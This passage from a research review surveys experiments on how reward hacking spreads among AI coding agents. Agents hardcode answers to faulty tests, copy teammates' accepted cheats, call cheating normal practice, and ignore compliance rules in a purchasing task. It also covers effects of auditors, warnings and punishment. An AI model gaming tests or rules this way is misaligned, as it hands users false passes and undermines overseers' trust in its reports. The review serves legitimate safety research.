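| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% | −4 | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus (Alibaba) | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% | +7 | 85.0% |
| All models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% | +14 | 79.2% |

Each model had 60 agents with each kind of teammate, for a total of 1,260 agents in 420 teams. The last column covers only teams where Agent 4 posted something.

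This experiment includes an honest teammate, whereas the 2009 experiment had no honest actor. In both messages, the teammate says that the test is broken and breaks the rule against discussing tasks. The 10.5-point difference between the messages therefore comes from what the teammate did about the test and how it described this, not from the interruption itself.

### One model accounts for most of the increase

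After a teammate admitted cheating, 278 of 420 agents cheated, compared with 264 of 420 with a silent teammate. The number of cheaters rose by 12 for DeepSeek and seven for Qwen, but fell by five for Kimi and Gemini combined. Without DeepSeek, the cheating rate rose from 60.3% (217 of 360) to 60.8% (219 of 360).

DeepSeek's increase from 47 cheats in 60 to 59 in 60 is too large to attribute to chance, but the changes in Qwen and Kimi could be due to chance.

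The odds ratio of 1.96 (95% interval 1.08 to 4.46) looks large beside a rise of 3.3 points because it compares agents running on the same model. Pooling all the agents regardless of model gives an odds ratio of only 1.16. The two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol don't contribute to the 1.96 because their cheating never varied.

In the other four models, cheating rose from 85.0% (204 of 240) to 90.8% (218 of 240). The odds rose from 5.7 (204/36) to 9.9 (218/22), a ratio of about 1.75. Adjusting for model and task accounts for the rest. Because most agents already cheated, a rise of 5.8 percentage points changed the odds a lot, as the number that did not cheat fell from 36 to 22. The same calculation without DeepSeek gives a ratio of about 1.11.

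The odds ratio fairly summarizes how these seven models responded, but it does not mean that a confession makes AI agents in general twice as likely to cheat. Two models cheated more, two cheated less and three did not change. If we treat the seven as a sample of models, the average rise of 3.3 points has a standard error of about 3.5, so the results are compatible with no average effect across models. The experiment does establish that one short message pushed DeepSeek V4 Pro from cheating most of the time to cheating nearly always.

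That conclusion has stronger statistical support than the 2009 result. Ozer and colleagues had 20 teams for each combination of model and teammate, and they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole teams, which accounts for agents in the same team influencing one another.

### When the message arrived

Some agents had already cheated before Agent 4 said anything. Among GPT-5.6 Sol agents, 86.1% passed the wrong test on their first run, which means they had read the tests and written in the expected answer. They then submitted their work without opening the chat. None of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents read Agent 4's message, so the GPT row in the table provides no evidence about how that model responds to a cheating teammate.

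Kimi has a milder version of the same problem. On the first run, 67.8% of its agents passed the wrong test, so only about a third had yet to decide when the message came. The first-run figure was 20.0% for DeepSeek and Qwen, the two models that moved towards cheating.

Ozer and colleagues conclude that peers influence only models that have not yet decided whether to cheat. They noticed this pattern after seeing the data, and it does not fit every model, because a message can arrive before the decision and still have no effect. Nearly all Gemini agents read the message, and only 3.3% passed the wrong test on their first run, yet almost all went on to cheat whatever Agent 4 had said. No Claude agent had cheated by its first run, and none did afterwards.

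The Claude models showed the clearest resistance. None of their 120 agents cheated after the admission, so their true rate is probably below about 3%. Most of them also told the user what Agent 4 had done. Opus did so in 90.0% of reports when the chat was unmonitored and 96.7% when the instructions mentioned an auditor, compared with 86.7% in both conditions for Sonnet and at most 20% for the other models. Two Opus agents also replied to Agent 4, urging it to tell its own user.

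In a second part of the experiment, half of the teams read that a human auditor reviewed their chat. Ozer and colleagues expected this to discourage forbidden talk about the tasks, but it raised the share of agents that posted about their task from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of these posts flagged the broken test, so the agents may have treated the auditor as someone to report to. Cheating was somewhat lower in the monitored teams with every kind of teammate (for example, 62.4% against 70.0% after a teammate admitted cheating), but this comparison was exploratory.

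So few agents posted that the experiment provides little evidence on whether cheating spreads between agents when none of them is a script. Among DeepSeek agents in teams where another real agent posted, 30 of the 46 that read the post cheated (65%), as did 15 of the 25 that did not read it (60%). The groups are too small to show whether the two rates really differ.

### The excuse spread too

Ozer and colleagues also found that cheating agents more often justified their cheating as normal or common practice after a teammate admitted cheating (13.7%, or 38 of 278) than when the teammate was silent (3.4%, or 9 of 264).

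This comparison has a weakness: it includes only agents that cheated, and the teammate affected which agents did. Counting all agents avoids this problem, and the difference remains. After the admission, 9.0% of agents cheated and called it normal, compared with 2.1% when the teammate was silent.

DeepSeek again accounts for much of the increase. Of its cheating agents, 21 of 59 made the claim after the admission, compared with 1 of 47 without it. In the other models combined, the share rose from 3.7% to 7.8%, which could be chance.

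Deciding what counts as a claim of normality takes judgment, and the coders agreed only moderately. Two AI judges read the agents' reasoning and final reports, with instructions to ignore anything quoted from Agent 4, and a human settled their disagreements. The judges gave the same code 93% of the time, but mostly by agreeing that no claim was present, because such claims were rare. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this kind of chance agreement, is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.52 between the judges and 0.41 between the final codes and a second human, who checked a sample without knowing the conditions.

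The figures are modest, but careless coding probably did not create the difference. The human checker found the claim in 7 of 56 agents that cheated after the admission and in none of the 52 that cheated with a silent teammate. That gap is slightly wider than the one in the final codes for the same sample.

Agents also tended to turn Agent 4's claim that everyone cheats on broken tests into a rule of their own group. After hearing from a single teammate, one Kimi agent reasoned that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites." This looks like the belief that the social-norms explanation of the 2009 experiment requires.

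But an agent can state such a belief without having acted on it. Among Kimi's agents, claims that cheating was normal rose from four to nine, while the number of cheats fell from 50 to 46. Since most Kimi agents had written in the expected answer before Agent 4 posted, some may have picked up an excuse for what they had already done.

### What an honest teammate changes

The honest message changed the cheating rate by more percentage points than the admission did. It cut the number of cheats from 264 to 234, with an odds ratio of 0.35 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.60). DeepSeek accounts for 20 of the 30 fewer cheats, Kimi for six, Qwen for three and Gemini for one. With DeepSeek excluded, the honest message lowered the cheating rate from 60.3% to 57.5%.

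Part of the reason is that cheating had more room to fall than to rise. In the four models that could change, only 36 agents stayed honest with a silent teammate, so the admission could have added at most 36 cheats, and it added 14. The honest message could have removed up to 204, and it removed 30. The honest message still had the larger effect when measured by odds ratio (0.35, equivalent to 2.9 in the other direction, against 1.96 for the admission), but the intervals overlap, so it is too early to say that good examples are generally more powerful than bad ones.

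*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found a much stronger effect of honest messages in a different setting. The instructions explicitly forbade special-casing the tests, but agents could open a shared record containing a teammate's cheating code. With the code in view and no chat message, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When an honest teammate posted a warning in the chat, 18 of 84 did.

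In the same experiment, the cheater endorsed the cheat in the chat to another group of agents that had already seen the code. Of these 84 agents, 53 cheated, almost the same number as with no message. DeepSeek's response to Agent 4 shows that words alone can sometimes be enough to prompt cheating, but Agent 4's words also described the method.

Vaid's other experiments show when a warning works:

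- **Repetition helped.** With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and two did after a second.
- **Placement mattered.** A note from an honest agent in the record itself, above that agent's code, had almost no effect (78 of 84 cheated, compared with 81 of 84).
- **Official approval undid much of the benefit.** After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if the record labeled it as accepted.

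These warnings named the faulty test and the rule, while Agent 4's honest message described only that agent's own behavior. Some of the large drop may come from repeating the rule, much as handbills asking library visitors not to litter reduced littering without anyone setting an example.

An honest example may not work in every team. Ozer and colleagues ran 60 additional teams whose three agents came from different developers. In these teams, 60.0% of agents with a silent teammate cheated, compared with 71.7% of those with a cheating teammate and 65.0% of those with an honest one. The lack of benefit from an honest teammate may be due to chance, since there were 60 agents for each kind of teammate and GPT-5.6 Sol was in 16 of the teams.

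### Whether the message needs a sender

An agent that changes its behavior after a teammate's message may be responding to the text rather than to the teammate. Ozer and colleagues did not test whether the same words would have the same effect without a sender, for example in an unsigned file.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this for factual and reasoning questions. They asked six small open models a question, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. They measured how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

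| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer, from "Person 1," "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Naming ordinary people as the source did not raise the rate. Most of the apparent conformity in this test was a response to a repeated assertion. The models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in Ozer's teams, so the exact proportions may not carry over. Even so, the missing control is a serious gap in much of the research on peer pressure among models.

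In one of Vaid's experiments, 4 of 60 agents cheated when working alone, and 12 of 60 did after seeing a working cheat with no named author. Attributing that cheat to a teammate whose work the system had accepted made no difference. In another experiment, 84 of 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's, while 72 of 84 copied the same code when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. The source can matter, but most of the copying happened even without a teammate.

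Models also differ in how easily any peer can move them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed nine models how every other agent in a group stood on one of 100 pairs of opinions, then asked the model to choose a side. A single formula described nearly all the results. The probability of choosing the first opinion was

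P = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where m is the state of the group, from −1 if everyone else holds the second opinion to +1 if everyone holds the first. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own bias towards the first opinion. The function tanh traces an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

Two models with the same β follow the majority equally strongly, but how much their choices visibly change also depends on their bias, h. When β is 2, a model with a slight bias toward the first opinion (h = 0.1) chooses it 60% of the time if the group is evenly split, but only 17% of the time if three-quarters of the group disagree. For a model with a strong bias (h = 1.5), the rate only falls from 99.8% to 98.2%.

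Cheating might work similarly, although De Marzo and colleagues studied opinions, not rule-breaking. If so, the Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol would be at the flat ends of the curve, where one teammate has little effect, and DeepSeek would be on the slope. A model that ignores a cheating teammate under one set of instructions might follow that teammate under instructions that make the choice less clear-cut.

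De Marzo and colleagues also found that groups could keep holding the opinion their members would not normally favor. In one case, they added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back when those agents left, even though no agent remembered earlier rounds. For other pairs of opinions, the group returned to its original view.

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), seven open models classified texts, read the answer and explanation of a peer that disagreed, and classified the texts again. How far a model shifted depended more on that model than on the peer. This fits Ozer's results, in which the same message had very different effects on different models.

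### Whether it matters whose side the teammate is on

The central finding of the 2009 paper was that people cheated more or less depending on the cheater's T-shirt. Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI agent likewise cheats more after a member of its own group cheats than after an outsider does. In the experiments by Ozer and colleagues, Agent 4 always belonged to the team. None of Vaid's 17 experiments included a rival. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told purchasing agents that a peer company had been fined or had escaped an audit, but did not vary whether that company was an ally or a competitor.

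The closest evidence concerns wrong answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models a question and the answers of seven peers, who all gave the same wrong answer. The peers belonged to the model's own group, to another group, or to no stated group. The groups were either arbitrary labels (Blue and Green), AI systems and humans, or model families.

| Groups | Followed own group | Followed peers with no stated group | Followed other group |
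|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Model families | 16.4% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| Average, with step-by-step reasoning | 8.1% | 6.7% | 5.6% |

On average, the agents imitated insiders more and outsiders less, as in the classroom results, but the effects were smaller than in people. In the 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues modeled theirs on, people gave an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time with no group labels, 58% when their own group gave it and 8% when another group did.

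The last row is the most relevant to coding agents, which usually reason before they act. When the models reasoned step by step, neither average difference was statistically significant, and only the Blue and Green labels still had a small effect. Repeating a wrong answer is also different from cheating, since the model may be treating its own group's answer as correct, whereas an agent that hardcodes an answer has usually seen that the test contradicts its instructions.

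Group labels also affected how the model responded to honest dissent. When one member of its own group gave the correct answer and the rest gave the wrong one, the model followed the majority about as often as before. When the lone correct answer came from the other group, the model followed its own group's wrong answer more often, 21.4% of the time. This is the reverse of what Vives and colleagues found in people, who cheated less after seeing an honest outsider. The effect also disappeared when the model used reasoning.

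*Truth or Tribe* grouped agents by how similar their assigned personalities were. Soffer and colleagues report that agents in that work were more likely to adopt a wrong answer from a peer that resembled them. Sharing an underlying model has a less consistent effect. In Laustsen's experiments, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was more easily swayed by a copy of itself than by other models, while Meta's Llama 70B was more easily swayed by other models.

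A group label alone may influence agents less when they have to give something up. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided ten points among their peers. When agents gave up nothing by giving points away, the label alone typically produced a gap of about six points in favor of their own group. The gap shrank to about two when they could keep the points instead. Agents showed much stronger favoritism after watching their group favor its own members for ten rounds. When a scripted history showed their group favoring the other side, all 15 OpenAI models also favored the other side.

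This suggests that calling a cheating agent a rival might have little effect unless agents have seen how each group usually behaves. When a member of either group was caught cheating in Chen's experiments, most models gave the cheat no points, and several were more lenient if the cheat came from their own group. But Chen didn't measure whether the agents started cheating themselves.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) had groups of five agents contribute to a shared fund. Revealing which model each player ran on had no effect, and neither did telling five of the six models that the other players were human or AI. This apparent null result is weaker than it looks, because those five models already contributed in 96% to 100% of cases, so a label had almost no room to increase cooperation. The study also had only five trials per condition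 and did not report how much the results varied.

The missing test could use five conditions. In four of them, Agent 4 would belong to either the agents' own team or a competing one, and would either cheat or behave honestly. The fifth would have a silent teammate for comparison. Detecting a rise in cheating from 50% to 60% would take roughly 390 agents per condition. The main run by Ozer and colleagues cost $51 in model fees, or about four cents per agent, so the whole test would cost about $80 for a model with similar fees. Finding suitable models and instructions would be harder. With a silent teammate, every model in Ozer's experiment either never cheated or cheated at least 78% of the time, and a fair test of both insiders and outsiders needs a model whose cheating rate has plenty of room to rise or fall.

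## Whether agents follow a norm, copy a method or reassess the risk

When an agent opens a teammate's cheating solution that was accepted, it can learn that the team may tolerate cheating, that a certain kind of code gets past the faulty test, and that nobody has punished the teammate for using it. Researchers have struggled to vary these one at a time in experiments on people. This is easier with agents, because everything an agent learns from a peer is text that an experimenter can edit line by line.

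Vaid examined this question most thoroughly, in 17 preregistered experiments. The results suggest that agents respond to both approval and working code, and that approval matters most when it comes from whatever grades the work. There is less evidence on punishment, and most of it comes from other studies.

### How cheating spread in Vaid's teams

Each agent worked on an impossible task, with one wrong answer in its visible tests. The rules forbade special-casing test inputs as well as changing the tests, which made them stricter than the rules Ozer and colleagues gave their agents. They also required an agent that could not finish the task to write ABORT and explain why.

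Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, software labeled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, and the instructions explained this. Since agents could pass every test only by cheating, the labels rewarded cheating.

The total of 20,111 agents makes the evidence look broader than it is. Vaid counted each agent once per round, and 9,167 of those counts came from a single experiment on large networks. Fourteen of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and most of the figures below describe only that model.

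In the first team experiment, 408 agents worked in teams of 4 or 16, and Vaid planted no cheats. In the first round, when the record was empty, 133 of them (33%) cheated. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat, so this gap may overstate how much cheating spread. Agents are probably more tempted to cheat on some problems than on others, and an agent working on one of those problems is more likely both to see a teammate cheat and to cheat itself. Similarly, two friends with the same inattentive invigilator may both cheat because they are poorly supervised, even if neither influences the other.

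Vaid avoided this in a later experiment by planting the record. When the record contained no cheating, 44% of agents cheated. When it contained one accepted cheat, 96% did, and when it contained three, all did. A single accepted cheat also raised cheating from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. These increases of 41 to 77 percentage points are at least as large as the largest increase in the experiments on people. Pooling ten comparisons across models gives an odds ratio of 119 (95% interval 72 to 197), although Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

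### What approval adds

The 44% of agents that cheated without seeing an example of cheating seem to have been responding to the sentence that explained the labels. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of the 68 that worked on a team with an empty record and didn't read it. Working alone probably explains little of this difference, because only 7% of lone agents cheated in an experiment without the sentence.

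The sentence told agents only that code gets accepted when it passes the visible tests, and the result involved no peer, example or method. The sentence apparently led many of them to treat passing as the goal, even though the rules still forbade special-casing.

Other experiments planted a teammate's cheat in the record and removed parts of the approval. The table puts the results in order.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
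|---|---|
| Empty record, no acceptance sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Acceptance sentence only | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Teammate's cheat, no label and no sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Teammate's cheat labeled "accepted," no sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Teammate's cheat and the sentence, no label | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" and the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The rows come from three experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the broad pattern is still informative. Most of the rise in cheating happened without any sign of approval. A teammate's code alone raised the rate from about 6% to 64%. Approval clearly mattered too, raising it further to 96%.

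An "accepted" label signals approval, but it also shows that the cheat succeeded and that nobody caught it. An agent may even conclude from the label that the faulty test is right and its own reading of the problem is wrong. Comparing accepted cheats with rejected ones therefore cannot separate norm-following from the other explanations.

One experiment suggests that agents' beliefs about the test matter. Vaid kept the accepted label but added a note above the code saying that the test was known to be faulty. The share of agents passing that test fell from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1, from 61% to 32% in gpt-5.6-terra and from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. If the label worked only as permission, the note should have made little difference, because the system had still accepted the cheat. But agents may have read the note as a hint that nobody wanted them to pass this test.

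A different edit provides more direct evidence against permission as the explanation. It added a header stating that the record described what teammates had done and was for information only. With the header, 80% of gpt-4.1 agents still passed the faulty test, compared with 86% without it. Either these agents did not need permission, or the disclaimer did not remove it.

Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. A probe, a measure computed from the model's internal activity, gave a score of 0 when the model worked alone and 1 when its instructions permitted cheating on the tests. The score was 0.49 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.61) when the model saw a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47) when it saw the same cheat without labels. The score was higher with the label, as permission would predict, but the intervals overlap, and seeing the cheat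 without labels accounted for most of the rise from 0.

Agents that copied an accepted cheat often cited its acceptance as their reason. One wrote that past records suggested the approach "was deemed acceptable." Vaid gives more weight to the experiments with labels than to these explanations, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behavior.

### Whose approval matters

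Vaid interprets the accepted label as a sign of what the group tolerates, in line with research on norms in people. But software assigned the labels, and no teammate had to approve of anything. In the 2009 classroom experiment, the closest equivalent to the software would be the experimenter who let the actor leave with ten dollars, since she decided what counted.

In the most direct test of a teammate's approval, the cheater endorsed the cheating in the team chat, and the rate of cheating barely changed. The record had no labels in this experiment, and 30 of 84 agents had stayed honest without the message, so cheating could have increased.

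This seems to conflict with the result from Ozer and colleagues, in which a scripted teammate's words alone made DeepSeek cheat more. A possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that Vaid's agents learned nothing new from the endorsement. They had already seen the teammate's code, so they knew what it had done and how. Ozer's agents learned of the cheat only from the teammate's admission, which included both the method and the claim that everyone did the same.

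Differences in the rules may also have mattered. The instructions in the Ozer experiment forbade editing the test file but didn't mention special-casing, so the agents could take "everyone does it" as a sign that special-casing was allowed. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against it.

It is also possible that the results don't conflict. With 84 agents in each condition, the endorsement could have lowered cheating by as much as 16 points or raised it by as much as 13. The admission's average effect across seven models was 3.3 points, and Vaid's experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. A proper test of the explanation would send the same message to agents that had seen the code and agents that had not, using one model and one set of rules.

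Language models respond to their peers' approval in some other settings. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) gave six models a preference for an apple or a banana as a room decoration, told them that other people preferred the other fruit, and asked them to vote. Four switched to the others' choice more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Five switched more often when the other people had seen the room and so might know better.

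A model can conform both to fit in and to be right. In the one model that Bito and colleagues examined internally, these two kinds of pressure also changed early processing in different ways. But voting about fruit breaks no rule, and a model that conforms when nothing is at stake may not do so when conforming would violate its instructions.

### What working code adds

If agents are only copying a method, its author should not matter. In Vaid's first experiment, an unsigned cheat increased cheating only a little, and crediting it to an accepted teammate made no further difference.

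In a later experiment, agents copied an accepted cheat more often when it was presented as a teammate's work than when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. The difference was a modest 14 percentage points, with an interval of about 7 to 23. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was presented as their own. In that case they could not have been following a peer, although they may still have been responding to the fact that the cheat had been accepted.

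How the code was written mattered more than its source. In another comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by an agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. This difference may also explain why the unsigned cheat had such a small effect. The experimenters had presumably written that cheat too, because Vaid tested it before any team had produced cheats to reuse.

If agents are following a norm, the style of the code probably shouldn't matter, because they can learn that the team tolerates cheating from a clumsy cheat as well as from a neat one. If they are looking for a solution they can use, a cheat that resembles their own work should be more useful. In the first experiment, though, every agent that cheated wrote its own code rather than simply pasting in what it saw.

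Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of cheat. Their agents saw code examples from a teammate that had learned to cheat during training. Cheats built into files that looked like ordinary test support generally spread more than bare commands that ended the tests early.

Agents also copied cheats that the system had rejected. Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected." When an AI reviewer read each submission, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Permission cannot explain this, because nearly all of these agents knew that the reviewer had rejected the cheat.

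Learning a method is the most natural explanation, but the reviewer experiment does not prove it. The agents still saw that a teammate had cheated, which is information about what others do even when someone in charge disapproves. Separating the effect of this information from the effect of learning a method would require describing a teammate's cheat without showing how it worked, or showing the code with no sign that anyone had used it. The unsigned cheat in Vaid's experiments comes closest, but Vaid's version may have been unappealing for other reasons.

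### When agents know a method and do not use it

Warnings from honest agents cut cheating sharply even though the cheating code remained in view (overall odds ratio 0.04, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.06), which shows that knowing a method is not enough to make agents cheat. The warnings were less effective after the system had accepted the cheat (odds ratio 0.14), and most agents still cheated in that case.

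Vaid had predicted this difference on the theory that acceptance acts as a norm. When agents are warned that cheating is wrong, an "accepted" label seems to contradict the warning. If agents are instead copying a method, there is no obvious reason for the label to matter here, because the code is equally useful with or without it.

Like the note in the record, the warning also told agents that the test was faulty, so it may have worked partly by correcting a mistaken belief about the task. Comparing a warning that mentions only the rule with one that mentions only the faulty test would show which part agents respond to.

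Vaid also tested whether agents that had seen an accepted cheat would cheat again on a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of them did, compared with 32% of agents that saw an empty record on both problems. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

An agent that had learned special-casing could have used it again on the new problem, because it works on almost any faulty test. An agent that had concluded that the team accepts cheating could also have kept that belief. Neither possibility explains why the effect would mostly disappear with a fresh agent, unless the notes left out the method or the belief.

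A simpler possibility is that agents continue whatever they have been doing. In the longer conversation, an agent could still see its own first solution, and Vaid's agents readily copied cheats presented as their own. If this explanation is right, much of the 70% comes from agents copying their own first solutions rather than from anything they learned about their teammates.

### Networks of 256 agents

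The largest experiment tested whether a cheat could spread without official approval. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted agent that cheated in every round and 64 planted agents that always submitted correct code. The remaining 191 agents saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, without labels. Vaid clustered some networks, so that an agent's neighbors were also neighbors of one another, and randomly shuffled the links in others.

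On one of the two programming problems, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It reached 34% in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones, but with so few networks, the difference could be due to chance. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

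On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated even though a planted cheater was present, so an example was not enough to start the spread. The network results therefore rest on a single problem, and Vaid does not explain why the two problems differed. Where cheating did not spread, the cheat may have been harder to adapt, or the faulty test may have been easier to recognize as wrong.

Even on the first problem, the planted cheater did not start all of the cheating. It had only six neighbors, about 3% of the live agents in its network, so most of the 11% that cheated in the first round could not have seen its code.

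A follow-up experiment suggested that one reason is seeing honest work fail. Only 2 of 314 agents cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. These agents had not seen anyone cheat, get approval or demonstrate a method, so norms, methods and risk do not cover every way in which peers can lead an agent to cheat.

### News that a peer was punished

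In Vaid's one test of punishment, the record included a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat and that the cheater had been penalized. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. The notice changed both the approval and the risk, so either could have caused the fall. About two-thirds of the agents still used a method that had just led to a teammate's punishment.

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) varied only what happened after another agent's edit. Three models worked on software repairs in which one test contradicted the task, and in some episodes they read that another agent had edited the test. In one version of this message nobody intervened, and in the other someone blocked the edit as a violation and undid it. No agent edited the test in any of the 104 episodes that included either message.

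This shows very little about whether risk matters, because the rate was already zero and could not fall. Most of the agents also had instructions not to treat an unpunished precedent as permission. Zhang's main measure counted only edits to the test file, not code that special-cased the answer. A forged message claiming that a human had authorized the edit had slightly more effect, with three edits in 52 episodes.

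Warning an agent that someone will check its own work is a more direct way to raise the risk. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, an earlier study with very similar impossible tasks, Ozer and Nti (2026) told some agents that a human auditor would review every change they made. The effect on cheating was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses.

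Ozer and Nti had far more success with one sentence that gave the written specification priority over the tests. Five of their seven models cheated in 65% to 100% of episodes without that sentence, and none of the seven cheated in any of 280 episodes with it. They added this condition after the main study, but the effect is too large to dismiss easily. It suggests that much of the cheating on these tasks comes from uncertainty about which instruction takes priority, and less from a belief that nobody is looking.

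### A purchasing agent and the Austin office

The best evidence that agents respond to a peer's punishment comes from a different kind of task, in which Okamoto and colleagues had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose among five suppliers of printer toner. The three suppliers without an environmental certificate charged $2,800 to $3,100, while the two certified suppliers charged $5,200 or more and took longer to deliver. In a note, the legal department said that a state regulation covered such purchases and, in most conditions, described the chance of an audit and the fine.

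Some requests ended with one of three remarks about the company's Austin office: that it had just been fined $4,800 for using an uncertified supplier, that it had used an uncertified supplier without being audited, or that it had used a certified supplier and passed an audit. The table gives the average share of choices that followed the regulation, calculated from each model's results.

| News about the Austin office | No fine in the legal note | Audit "unlikely," $2,400 fine |
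|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 45% |
| Fined for breaking the rule | 92% | 80% |
| Broke the rule and escaped an audit | 52% | 30% |
| Followed the rule and passed an audit | 91% | 71% |

These averages include large differences between models. With the small fine, news that the Austin office had paid a penalty raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. It had little effect on GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall.

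Hearing of an escape lowered compliance significantly in only two models, Nemotron 3 Super (by 41 points) and Grok (by 28), but the effect is probably more widespread. Ten of the twelve models complied less after hearing of the escape when the fine was small, and ten did when the note mentioned no fine. Each figure for a single model rests on at most 25 trials, too few to detect a modest change. Several models also complied so rarely under the small fine that their compliance could not fall much further.

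The size of the response to the fine is harder to explain by risk alone. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, and the company would keep that saving even if an auditor caught it. If p is the chance of being caught and F is the fine, breaking the rule saves money on average when

p × F < $2,400

This holds for any chance of getting caught below 100% with the $2,400 fine in the legal note, and below 50% with the $4,800 fine in the news from Austin. An agent that cared only about money would therefore have to go from thinking an audit was unlikely to thinking it was more likely than not, on the evidence of one office. Grok may have updated that strongly, but the message also said that the legal department wanted people to keep the fine in mind, which an agent could easily take as an instruction to comply.

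The other messages have similar problems. The message that the Austin office had escaped also said that it had saved about $2,400, which drew attention to the benefit as well as the low risk. News of the compliant office raised compliance almost as much as news of the fine did. That would be evidence for a norm if the message hadn't also reported an audit and said that the legal department was happy. To isolate risk, the messages would have to differ only in whether the office got caught.

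Breaking the regulation also differs somewhat from cheating on a test. The saving went to the company, and the legal note stated that the regulation covered the purchase but did not state that the agent had to choose a certified supplier. When the note included this requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

The same study allows a rough comparison of risk and permission. When an audit was "likely" and the fine was $7,200, Grok, Gemini and Gemma 4 31B followed the regulation in 87% to 100% of trials. When a note from the procurement director authorized any supplier, compliance fell to 0% for all three, although the audit risk and the fine were unchanged. GPT-OSS-120B complied in every trial, with or without the note. The director had also promised to handle any compliance questions, so the note may have worked partly by making the violation someone else's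 responsibility.

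## How far cheating spreads, and which models pass it on

Cheating that passes from one agent to another should die out if agents copy imperfectly and honest work keeps arriving alongside the cheats. It should grow, and could take over, if each successful cheat leads to more than one further cheat. In Vaid's networks, cheating rose on one programming problem and never started on another.

Researchers also disagree about whether the tendency to spread cheating is a property of the model or of the group. If it is a property of the model, a developer can learn how a team of copies will behave by testing one copy alone, but otherwise such a test could miss the problem. The most detailed evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who tracked cheating from agent to agent after the original cheater had left.

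### Passing a cheat to a teammate

Hu and colleagues first trained two small open models until they cheated. The models read invented documents that mentioned ways of fooling the test software, then practiced on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems, earning a reward whenever flawed test software reported a pass. Their instructions during this practice did not mention cheating. One model learned mainly to put its cheat in an extra support file, and the other mainly to stop the tests early.

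Each of these models then served as a teammate to 14 other models, called targets, that had not had this training. Each target saw three, five or ten of the teammate's solutions to different problems, with a note that each had passed the automated grader, and then wrote a solution to a new problem. The researchers counted a solution as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed grader and failed a stricter one. They checked 400 of these cases by hand and agreed with every one.

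The table shows how often some of the targets copied the support-file cheat. The last column covers only problems that the target failed on its first attempt.

| Target model | Three examples | Five examples | Ten examples | After a failed attempt, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 72.0% | 76.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
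| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 8.7% |
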